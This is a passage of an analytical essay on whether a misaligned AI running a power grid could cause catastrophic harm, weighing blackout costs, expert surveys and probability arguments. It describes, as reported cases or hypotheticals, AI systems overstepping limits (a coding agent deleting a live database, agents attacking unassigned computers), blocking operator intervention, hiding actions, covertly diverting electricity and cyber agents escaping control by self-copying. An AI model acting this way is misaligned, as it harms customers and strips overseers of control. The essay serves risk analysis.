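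Texas had roughly 30 times as many deaths as the Iberian peninsula, although less than a tenth as many people lost power. The Texas outage lasted longer and came in freezing weather, while the Iberian one came in a mild April. Anyone estimating the harm from an AI failure would therefore need to know how long the outage lasted and in what season, as well as how many customers it affected.

### How a blackout reaches water, hospitals, fuel and food

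Most essential services can ride out a short power failure, but their reserves run out at different times.

Water utilities use electric pumps to fill towers and reservoirs, which keep supplying homes by gravity during a blackout until they run low. When the pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, when pipes also froze and burst, nearly half of the state's people had to boil their tap water or had none.

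Hospitals have diesel generators. US accreditation rules require them to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they may not store enough fuel to last that long. Patients who use oxygen machines at home may have only a few hours of battery, and dialysis clinics need power and clean water.

Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, so a long blackout also makes it harder to keep generators running. The Texas inquiry found that utilities had cut off power to gas wells and processing plants that nobody had registered as critical. As a result, less gas reached the power stations, which then produced even less electricity.

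Without power, food lasts about four hours in a closed refrigerator and two days in a full freezer. After that, households depend on shops that may not be able to take card payments, and on warehouses and lorries that are running out of diesel.

*Business Blackout*, a report by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that cuts power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, D.C. According to Insurance Journal, deaths rise in the scenario as health and safety systems fail, ports close, and water pumps stop. The report estimates the cost at $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

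The harm can grow faster than the length of the blackout, because twelve hours without power mostly draws down reserves, while after a week nearly all of them have run out. Whether people regain control of the grid in one day or ten may matter more than how many of them lose power at the start. Recovery time also depends on government coordination, and CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says US agencies need to coordinate better even in smaller cyberattacks.

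### What a $100 billion attack would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, written by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI governance research group GovAI in July 2026, estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

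The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid offers a rough comparison. Assuming 2.5 people per customer and a four-hour outage, the 225,000 customers affected represent about 94,000 person-days without power. The attack GovAI describes would cause 700 million, about 7,500 times as many. The United States has had no larger attack to use for comparison. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official said the threat was escalating.

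GovAI looked at two ways to cause so much damage. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. GovAI found no single technical step that holds attackers back. The main constraint seems to be organisational, because they would have to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor threshold for taking costly precautions against that scenario alone. An AI system that let fairly unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it without AI, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside an active conflict. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier, and GovAI considers them a potentially more useful threshold.

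If cost rises in proportion to person-days without power, $10 billion corresponds to about 10 million people losing power for a week. Accidents have already reached that lower figure. The official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone. So the gap of four orders of magnitude reflects what attackers have done so far more than how much damage a blackout can do.

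The Texas blackout also suggests that an outage may do $100 billion of damage without affecting 100 million people. GovAI's figures work out to about $143 per person per day. Even if all 4.5 million Texans who lost power had been without it for the full four days, the lower estimate of the loss would come to more than $4,000 per person per day. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because burst pipes and the cold itself caused part of that loss. But a badly timed failure of one state's grid can cost far more than a national average would suggest.

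### What carries over to an AI already in control

GovAI studied people who use AI to attack a grid from outside. Part of its analysis also applies to an AI system that already runs one, and a simple formula helps to separate the parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the yearly risk from a type of attack into four factors:

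expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

In a made-up example, ten groups each make one attempt a year, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind and found that AI could increase any of the four factors: the number of groups, how often they try, their chance of success, and the damage. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

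The harm factor also applies to an AI in control of a grid. Customers who lose power for a week suffer the same loss whoever or whatever cut them off, so an AI system would also have to cause a blackout as large as the one GovAI considers to do comparable damage under comparable conditions.

The other factors change when an AI system runs dispatch, because it doesn't need to break in and it sends thousands of orders a day without counting as an attacker. The chance of success is then the chance that it pursues the wrong end (the Ends premise) multiplied by the chance that staff fail to stop it in time (the Recovery premise).

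GovAI's constraint on coordination applies only partly to an AI system that runs a grid. Within one operator's area, the system would already be connected to many of the plants and batteries, which an outside group would have to reach one by one. Across a continent, it would face much the same problem as human attackers, because neighbouring areas have different owners and software. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that AI systems can organise themselves in large numbers, but they were working on computers and never had to keep power lines out of service while repair crews tried to restore them.

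Fear of retaliation may not deter an AI system at all, because it has no territory to lose and might not take the threat of war into account. But the attackers GovAI considers want to do as much damage as possible, while a misaligned controller would cause harm only as a by-product.

Sustaining the blackout would be the hardest part. Human crews restarted the Iberian grid in less than a day because the lines and power stations were intact. An outage would last several weeks only if equipment that is hard to replace were damaged, the AI system defeated repeated attempts to restart the grid, or the utility no longer had staff who knew how to restart it. Large transformers, for example, are hard to replace because manufacturers build them to order and may take years to deliver them. Of the three possibilities, the loss of skilled staff follows most directly from relying on AI for a long time.

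### Estimates in the trillions

Stix and colleagues estimate much higher costs for two infrastructure disasters that Kalra and Boudreaux had described for RAND, and they class both as bounded loss of control.

In the grid scenario, AI systems impose longer and longer blackouts to keep supply and demand in balance, and by 2028 some of them block human intervention. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months. They multiplied the missing energy by the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they do not receive:

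low estimate: 82 million MWh × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

high estimate: 246 million MWh × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The midpoint is $2.26 trillion. (Their paper gives the low figure as $0.82 billion, but the multiplication yields trillions.)

The price per megawatt-hour comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours and may not apply over three months. People adapt to regular power cuts by buying generators or moving their work to other hours, which would lower the cost. But businesses that survive a day of cuts may fail after ten weeks of them, which would raise it. GovAI's figures imply a much lower price. At average US consumption, 100 million people use about 22 million MWh in a week, so $100 billion in damage is roughly $4,500 per MWh. At that price, the grid scenario would cost about $0.4 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

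Stix and colleagues estimate the harm at $13.3 trillion in the other scenario, in which an AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and other services. They based this estimate on two hurricanes. Maria caused $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87 percent of the island's yearly economic output. The same share of US output would be $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation for Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, gave $1.28 trillion. The estimate is the midpoint of these two results.

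Hurricane Maria gives a reasonable idea of what months without power do to people. The last customers in Puerto Rico waited about 11 months for reconnection, and a study commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the storm. Maria is a poor guide to the harm from a software failure, however. That harm could be smaller, because the wind destroyed houses, roads and power lines that would still be standing if computers were locked. It could also be larger, because Puerto Rico received crews and supplies from the mainland, while a country that lost power everywhere at once would have far less help.

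The midpoint also looks more precise than it is, since the higher figure is 20 times the lower one. If Stix and colleagues had averaged the two on a logarithmic scale, which suits figures so far apart, they would have got about $5.7 trillion. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues more generally that nobody knows how losses from AI-caused failures of energy systems would be distributed, including how likely the most extreme ones are. These estimates show that a long failure could be enormously expensive, but they can't establish how large a loss to expect.

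Dollar estimates are even less useful for the most severe harms. Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion, partly by using a method that values a life at $50,000. That is about 240 times the figure for the grid scenario, but few people would consider 240 such blackouts as bad as extinction.

### From a blackout to extinction

Some people have claimed that a long blackout could destroy a society. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress it was in the correct range to estimate that 90 percent of Americans would die within a year of losing their infrastructure. That estimate came from a novel, and no modern country has gone through anything comparable. Even if it were right, some 30 million Americans would survive. More than 600 million people elsewhere have no electricity at home. Many of them rely on trade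 and medicine from electrified countries, but a grid failure could not kill them all.

RAND's 2025 report used an even higher threshold for harm, human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, not power grids.

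The team ruled out nuclear war as a cause of human extinction because some people would probably survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off. They judged disease a plausible threat, but thought it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone that way. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to eventually revive the species. They also found that certain greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could in principle make the planet uninhabitable.

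Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going without people to maintain it. A misaligned grid controller fits those conditions badly. It would not be trying to kill everyone, and a national blackout would alert the whole world. The blackout would also endanger the electricity the system needs to keep going as people disappear.

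The report is less reassuring about grids than it may seem. The team left out societal collapse, so a disaster that killed millions but left billions alive would not count as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, and Vermeer accepts that someone might unintentionally create a system with all four abilities. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

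*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what would have to fail between an initial accident and a permanent disaster. In its sequence for sudden catastrophes, an AI-related failure has serious physical effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers on a vast scale, and attempts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. The Texas and Iberian blackouts are evidence for the early steps, because in both a failure spread through a large network, but against the later ones, because people restored the power within days.

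A blackout could still make some other catastrophe worse. Laboratories can't develop a vaccine without reliable power, and a government busy supplying cities with water has less capacity to deal with a second emergency. But the argument that humanity could go extinct would then rest on the other threat.

### A grid that works for other ends

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the permanent loss of human power as a separate outcome that comes about in its own way. They define it as people losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. This is close to gradual disempowerment, except that the loss must be permanent. It could happen without a sudden disaster, and people might remain alive and materially well off.

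A grid could be part of such a process while it keeps running and its customers rarely notice anything wrong. If an AI system diverted 1 percent of US electricity to its own ends, it would take about 39 million MWh a year. At the price per MWh that GovAI's blackout implies, the loss would be about $174 billion a year. But that price is for sudden outages. If customers knew about the shortage in advance and gave up only their least valuable uses, worth perhaps $200 per MWh, the loss would be just under $8 billion a year. At that rate, the diversion would take about 13 years to do as much economic damage as GovAI's blackout does in a week.

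By that measure the sudden collapse is much worse, and it would almost certainly kill more people in its first month. But everyone would have to respond to it, while a small diversion could continue until the staff who might have ended it have retired.

An AI system's control of a grid would not be enough to make the loss of human control permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing decisions to AI doesn't have this result while people keep effective authority, alternatives, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Grid electricity has more alternatives than most essential services. A town that distrusts the national network can buy solar panels, batteries and a generator, though its power will cost more and be less reliable. An AI system could prevent this only if it also had power over the factories that make the equipment, the software inside it, or the money and permits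 the town needs to install it.

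## Whether the scenario is only science fiction, and how likely it is

Writers imagined people losing control of the machines that kept them alive long before any computer could run a power grid, so critics who call the scenario science fiction are right about where many people first encountered it. But calling it science fiction combines four objections: that the idea comes from stories, that it gives machines human motives, that it is too vague to test, and that it distracts from present harms.

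### Three fictional forerunners

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, light and food. They have given up the respirators that once let them visit the surface. Each person knows a few duties well, but nobody understands the Machine as a whole anymore. When the music develops faults and the bath water begins to stink, people complain, then get used to it. Later their beds stop arriving, and the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, turns out to need repair itself. The people of Sumatra are told to learn how the central power station in France works, but too late to save the Machine.

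Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052, when four Machines each manage the economy of one region of the world. They begin to make small errors, which turn out to be deliberate and harm people who oppose the Machines. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they protect their own position.

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories set up during a war keep making and delivering goods that the survivors would rather produce themselves. They can't persuade the network to shut down before it uses up the remaining raw materials. The survivors trick neighbouring factories into fighting over rare materials, then discover that a ruined factory is sending out metal seeds that build new factories.

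| Premise | "The Machine Stops" | "The Evitable Conflict" | "Autofac" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People handed over everything | People handed over the economy | People handed over production |
| Ends | The Machine needs none of its own; it wears out | Humanity's good, as the Machines interpret it | Production that people no longer want |
| Resources | No | Partly: the Machines protect their position | Yes: the factories use up materials and copy themselves |
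| Recovery | Nobody knows how to repair it | The Machines hide what they are doing | Every attempt to stop the network fails |
| Harm | The underground civilisation dies | A few opponents suffer small losses | Survivors may run out of raw materials |

Only "Autofac" comes close to the full scenario. Forster's story is the most useful of the three to a power company, even though it has no misaligned machine, because the company could check whether it is doing what the characters do. They throw away the equipment they would need to manage without the Machine, tolerate small faults and forget how the Machine works as a whole.

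### Stories and human motives

An idea's origin in fiction is weak evidence of whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, and a time machine in an 1895 novel, which is still fictional technology. A reader in 1914 would have had to study physics to tell the good prediction from the bad one. Turing and Wiener also reached versions of the concern about losing control of AI by thinking about how machines work.

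Stories can mislead people about how likely something is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which some people estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher figures, although any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. The extra detail made the event easier to imagine but less likely. A vivid account of an AI system rationing electricity can raise people's estimates in the same way.

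The complaint about human motives is sound against scenarios in which machines hate people or want power, but it is much weaker against this scenario's central mechanism. A controller that has learned to reduce demand needs no motive to keep disconnecting customers even when the voltage is too high.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues found the same dispute among the AI experts they surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some held that AI systems have no goals of their own and only reproduce human values. One expert responded with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while working through a checklist it wrote for itself. The agent's subtask conflicts with what its user wants, and the user loses the data whether or not anyone calls the subtask a goal.

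The complaint is still a useful warning not to expect machines to defend themselves as people would, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own runs.

### Whether the scenario is too vague to test

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University take the risk seriously but think most descriptions of it are poor. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), they complain that AI safety researchers mainly show that a catastrophe is conceivable and seldom explain how a misaligned system would turn its aims into large-scale damage. A government that reads those researchers could therefore reasonably decide to wait for clearer signs. Apollo Research's review supports the complaint, since only 12 of its 40 scenarios were specific enough for a cost estimate.

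Dubber and Lazar describe how states could lose control of military AI cyber agents, software that would plan and carry out cyberattacks without a person directing each step. States would have reason to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life is a powerful means of coercion. A small state without nuclear weapons might want an agent that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed its government. These incentives could push states to deploy agents before fully testing them. An agent that escaped control could keep operating by copying itself, whereas an armed drone would eventually run out of fuel and ammunition.

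They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon. By their account, AI tools in 2025 could do most of the work at every stage of a cyberattack except the last, when the attacker decides what to do inside the network. The remaining problem was combining the tools into one reliable system.

Evidence can strengthen or weaken a claim stated this way. AISI's tests in 2026, in which single agents completed whole attacks on undefended simulated networks, support it. Repeated failures against well-defended industrial networks would weaken it. However, the mechanism supports the full scenario less well than a related one, in which an agent attacks infrastructure because its designers built it to. Such an agent could black out a region without steering any electricity toward ends of its own. The account also doesn't explain how an agent designed for sabotage would come to run a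 grid for months.

Insurers have a more general method for making imagined disasters precise. The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One example specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, including the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. *Dark Speculation* proposes doing the same for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one was, so that nobody assessed their own scenario. Repeating the exercise would gradually reduce the number of possible disasters that nobody had thought of. It could also calm people, because a frightening idea may look much less likely once somebody has to write out each step.

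A detailed scenario for power grids would include the network, the weather, the software's permissions and the number of repair crews on duty. An engineer could then object to a particular step, which is impossible when the scenario is only that an AI "takes over the grid". Insurance underwriters would still have no past claims to work from, so their prices could be precise but inaccurate.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

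AI already causes harm through fraud, discrimination and surveillance, and critics fear that talk of runaway machines draws attention away from these harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of immediate harm or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

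That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and the scarce resource may be regulators' time rather than public worry. A regulator with ten engineers that spends a year on rogue AI has less time for faulty voltage settings, which contributed to a blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Whether concern about losing control of AI conflicts with a power company's work on more familiar risks depends on what the company does about it. Practising manual operation, keeping a protected copy of relay settings and maintaining a second dispatch program would also help against storms, software faults and human attackers. Spending on research into the hidden goals of language models would not prevent ordinary outages, such as those caused by trees touching power lines.

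### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue at length that such scenarios are a poor guide to policy. They consider AI important and compare it to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades while people remained in charge of it.

They argue that new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. A laboratory can improve a model within months, but an organisation has to change how people work to benefit from it. One of their examples is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they had redesigned buildings and production lines around electric power, which took about 40 years. In fields where mistakes can kill people, testing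 and regulation slow adoption further.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A very capable program has little power if nobody connects it to anything. They expect that as AI improves, more and more human work will consist of controlling it: setting its tasks, checking its results, limiting its permissions and building devices that halt it when something goes wrong. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

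From this they conclude that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk they discuss. People do not know whether it can happen at all, whereas with some other risks they know roughly what could happen and are unsure only how often it will. The usual stories assume that somebody gives an AI system great power before it has proved itself with less. A system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail in those smaller roles first. By this reasoning, a program that left the same 10,000 homes cold all night in a small trial would never get to run a national network.

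Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that alignment researchers assume AI systems will act on their own where the stakes are high, but that organisations do not run safety-critical systems that way. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat AI safety more like cybersecurity, as a continuing search for specific weaknesses with no final solution.

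Power companies have so far behaved much as the essay predicts, and none has given AI general control of a high-voltage network. The essay's argument is strongest against the idea that operators will soon hand over a whole grid to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from earlier tests is weaker, because a controller trained only on power shortages would pass every trial that involved a shortage. People also don't approve every action of safety-critical equipment. Relays trip and Autobidder trades without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such devices have narrow jobs, and they do, but a utility can gradually widen a program's job. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them.

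Adoption may also go faster than the comparison with factories suggests, because an AI assistant may require only a login, whereas an electric motor required a new building. Some infrastructure staff already use such tools without approval. But a login does not give anyone authority over circuit breakers, so this argument applies more to advice and paperwork than to direct control.

Other critics dispute the comparison itself. Prospect (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. This matters for supervision because an engineer can calculate what an electrical transformer will do under a given load, but nobody can do the same for a large language model. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published in 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it doesn't refute the argument,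 and the same objection could be made to warnings about AI, since some people enjoy disaster stories.

The post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word for what Narayanan expects, which its writer understands to be gradual progress, over a few decades, toward systems that could replace people in much of their work. If this reading is right, the two sides disagree more about the pace of change than about where it leads. Slow change would give utilities time to find faults and write rules, but over the same period they could lose the staff who can run a network by hand, since gradual disempowerment needs no sudden leap in AI. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* therefore weakens the Control premise for the near future more than it weakens the Recovery premise for the distant future.

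### The objection from many steps

A sceptic can accept that each premise is possible and still think the full scenario very unlikely, because it requires all five to be true. The probability of that is the probability of the first premise multiplied by the probability of each later premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Premise, if those above it are true | Sceptic | Worried observer |
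|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ends | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Resources | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recovery | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harm | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.0009, or 0.09 percent | 0.03, or 3 percent |

The sceptic arrives at about one chance in 1,100 and the worried observer at about one in 33. These estimates differ by a factor of 33, even though the two people differ by no more than 0.3 on any premise. Someone who argues about the final number without looking at the premises will probably miss where the two disagree.

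Multiplying the probabilities is correct arithmetic, but it can mislead in several ways. One is that the answer can depend on how many steps someone divides the scenario into. Suppose the worried observer's 0.8 for Control is split into four steps: a company builds the software, a regulator allows it, a utility buys it, and staff let it act alone. If the observer cautiously gives each of these 0.8 as well, Control falls to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, although nothing about the world has changed. People rarely give a step 0.95 or 0.99, even when that would be accurate, so a long enough list can make almost any event look improbable.

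Another problem is that the premises may share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes very capable. If it does, the worried observer's figures apply, and the scenario has a 3 percent chance. If it does not, the five figures are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the chance is 0.002 percent. The overall chance is the average of the two, or about 1.5 percent. Averaging the figures for each premise first gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to only 0.27 percent. This mistake makes the scenario look less than a fifth as likely as it is, because it ignores that if one premise is true, the others are more likely to be true.

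A shared cause can also make one premise less likely when another is true. An AI system that gathers electricity or passwords may be easier to notice than one that does not, in which case the Resources premise would make a failure of Recovery less likely. At each step, anyone using the method has to consider what the earlier steps would have revealed to the people in the control room.

The figures also describe only one route to disaster. A blackout does not need the Resources premise, and if the sceptic removes it and keeps the others unchanged, the chance rises from 0.09 to 0.3 percent. That is probably too high, since a system with fewer resources should be easier to stop. There are also many grids, and if ten of them each had an independent 0.09 percent chance of the full scenario, the chance of it happening on at least one would be about 0.9 percent. If all ten used the same model from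 the same supplier, that chance could be lower, but several disasters might happen together.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith used this method in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He gave his own probabilities for a series of events before 2070, each conditional on the previous ones.

| Premise, in simplified form | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI agents that plan well and understand the world strategically | 65% |
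| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, and he presented the figures as personal judgements.

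For a power grid, the product of the first four lines, about 14 percent, is more relevant than the final result. It is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of more than $1 trillion in damage, an amount within the range that Stix and colleagues calculated for three months of rationed electricity. But the estimate covers every kind of damage by every kind of AI agent, so the share that involves grids is unknown and may be very small.

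Dubber and Lazar object to this way of reasoning because a product of guesses gives a government nothing definite to do. That is true of the product but not of the individual guesses. If two people disagree only about Recovery, they can find out how long a utility needs to disconnect its AI system.

### What experts estimate

Saeri and colleagues' survey is among the broadest recent attempts to collect such judgements. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then change their answers. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

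They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
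| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The third row is closest to the grid scenario, but its 17 percent within five years covers everything from a costly blackout to the end of humanity, because "catastrophic" had a broad meaning. It included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or a collapse of infrastructure across a continent, with "multiple countries without power" as an example. The Texas blackout of 2021, at $80 billion to $130 billion, might have qualified on cost alone. Read literally, the example would even cover the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which ended within a day.

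The survey also covers every industry. Its question about which parts of the economy were most vulnerable grouped utilities with shops and transport, so it produced no separate figure for electricity. One participating expert expected many narrow agents with jobs such as managing a power grid or maximising profit, rather than one superintelligence, and thought they would cause many smaller failures with real economic damage.

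The panel probably leaned toward concern. Some participants had nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks they knew about, which are often the ones that worry them. Saeri and colleagues say that specialists tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but these estimates are lower than the panel's partly because they use a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The survey ended before the incidents of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

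Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these risks were independent, the chance that at least one would happen by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against that calculation. The risks overlap, and a single disaster could count under several headings.

Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several figures for "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent. Elon Musk has said around 20 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25 percent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a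 number is "just making a wild guess".

These people are guessing about different events. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A national blackout that lasted three weeks and killed thousands of people would fall outside most of these definitions. Almost none of the published estimates concern grids, and nobody can derive the probability of the grid scenario from them. They do show that worry about AI in general is common among people who build it, which is a reason to examine the scenario.

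### Whether a small chance justifies precaution

Many people who think the scenario unlikely still want to prepare for it. They argue that it can be worth spending a lot of money to avoid a small chance of a very large harm. Other industries accept this reasoning. US nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep severe damage to a reactor's core below about one accident in 10,000 years of operation.

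The sceptic and the worried observer could agree about some policies even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 33. Suppose the full scenario would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $900 million at the sceptic's invented figure of 0.09 percent and $30 billion at the worried observer's 3 percent. A programme of manual drills that cost $100 million and halved the chance would save $450 million in expected damage even by the sceptic's figure. Keeping all AI off the grid at a cost of $50 billion would not be worth it for either of them, even if it removed the risk completely.

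Critics reply that this kind of argument could justify spending money to prevent any disaster someone can imagine, because if the imagined harm is large enough, its probability hardly matters. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version of the story, a mugger with no weapon promises his victim an enormous reward later for handing over his wallet now. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can make the deal seem worthwhile by promising a larger reward.

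People can also use the argument to support opposite policies. Suppose somebody claims a 0.09 percent chance that removing AI from grids would lead to a trillion-dollar collapse, because people could not coordinate millions of batteries without it. By the same calculation, the utility should keep the AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that doing something and doing nothing both carry risks, so a rule that forbids all serious risks forbids every choice.

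The objection works against anyone who relies only on the size of the harm. A chance of one in 1,100 is well within the range that engineers and insurers normally plan for, so if that figure is roughly right, the grid scenario is not a case of Pascal's mugging. But the figure is invented, and the true chance could be a thousand times lower. The expected loss would then be $900,000, and the drills would need some other justification.

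The case for insuring against a risk depends on evidence for the individual steps, not just on how bad the outcome would be, and for the grid scenario that evidence is uneven. AI agents have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack, and trained systems have learned the wrong goals, but no AI system has taken over a high-voltage network or kept operators from controlling one. A utility can therefore prioritize measures against the steps that have some evidence, such as removing permissions an assistant does not need, and ask for more evidence before it pays for protection against the rest.
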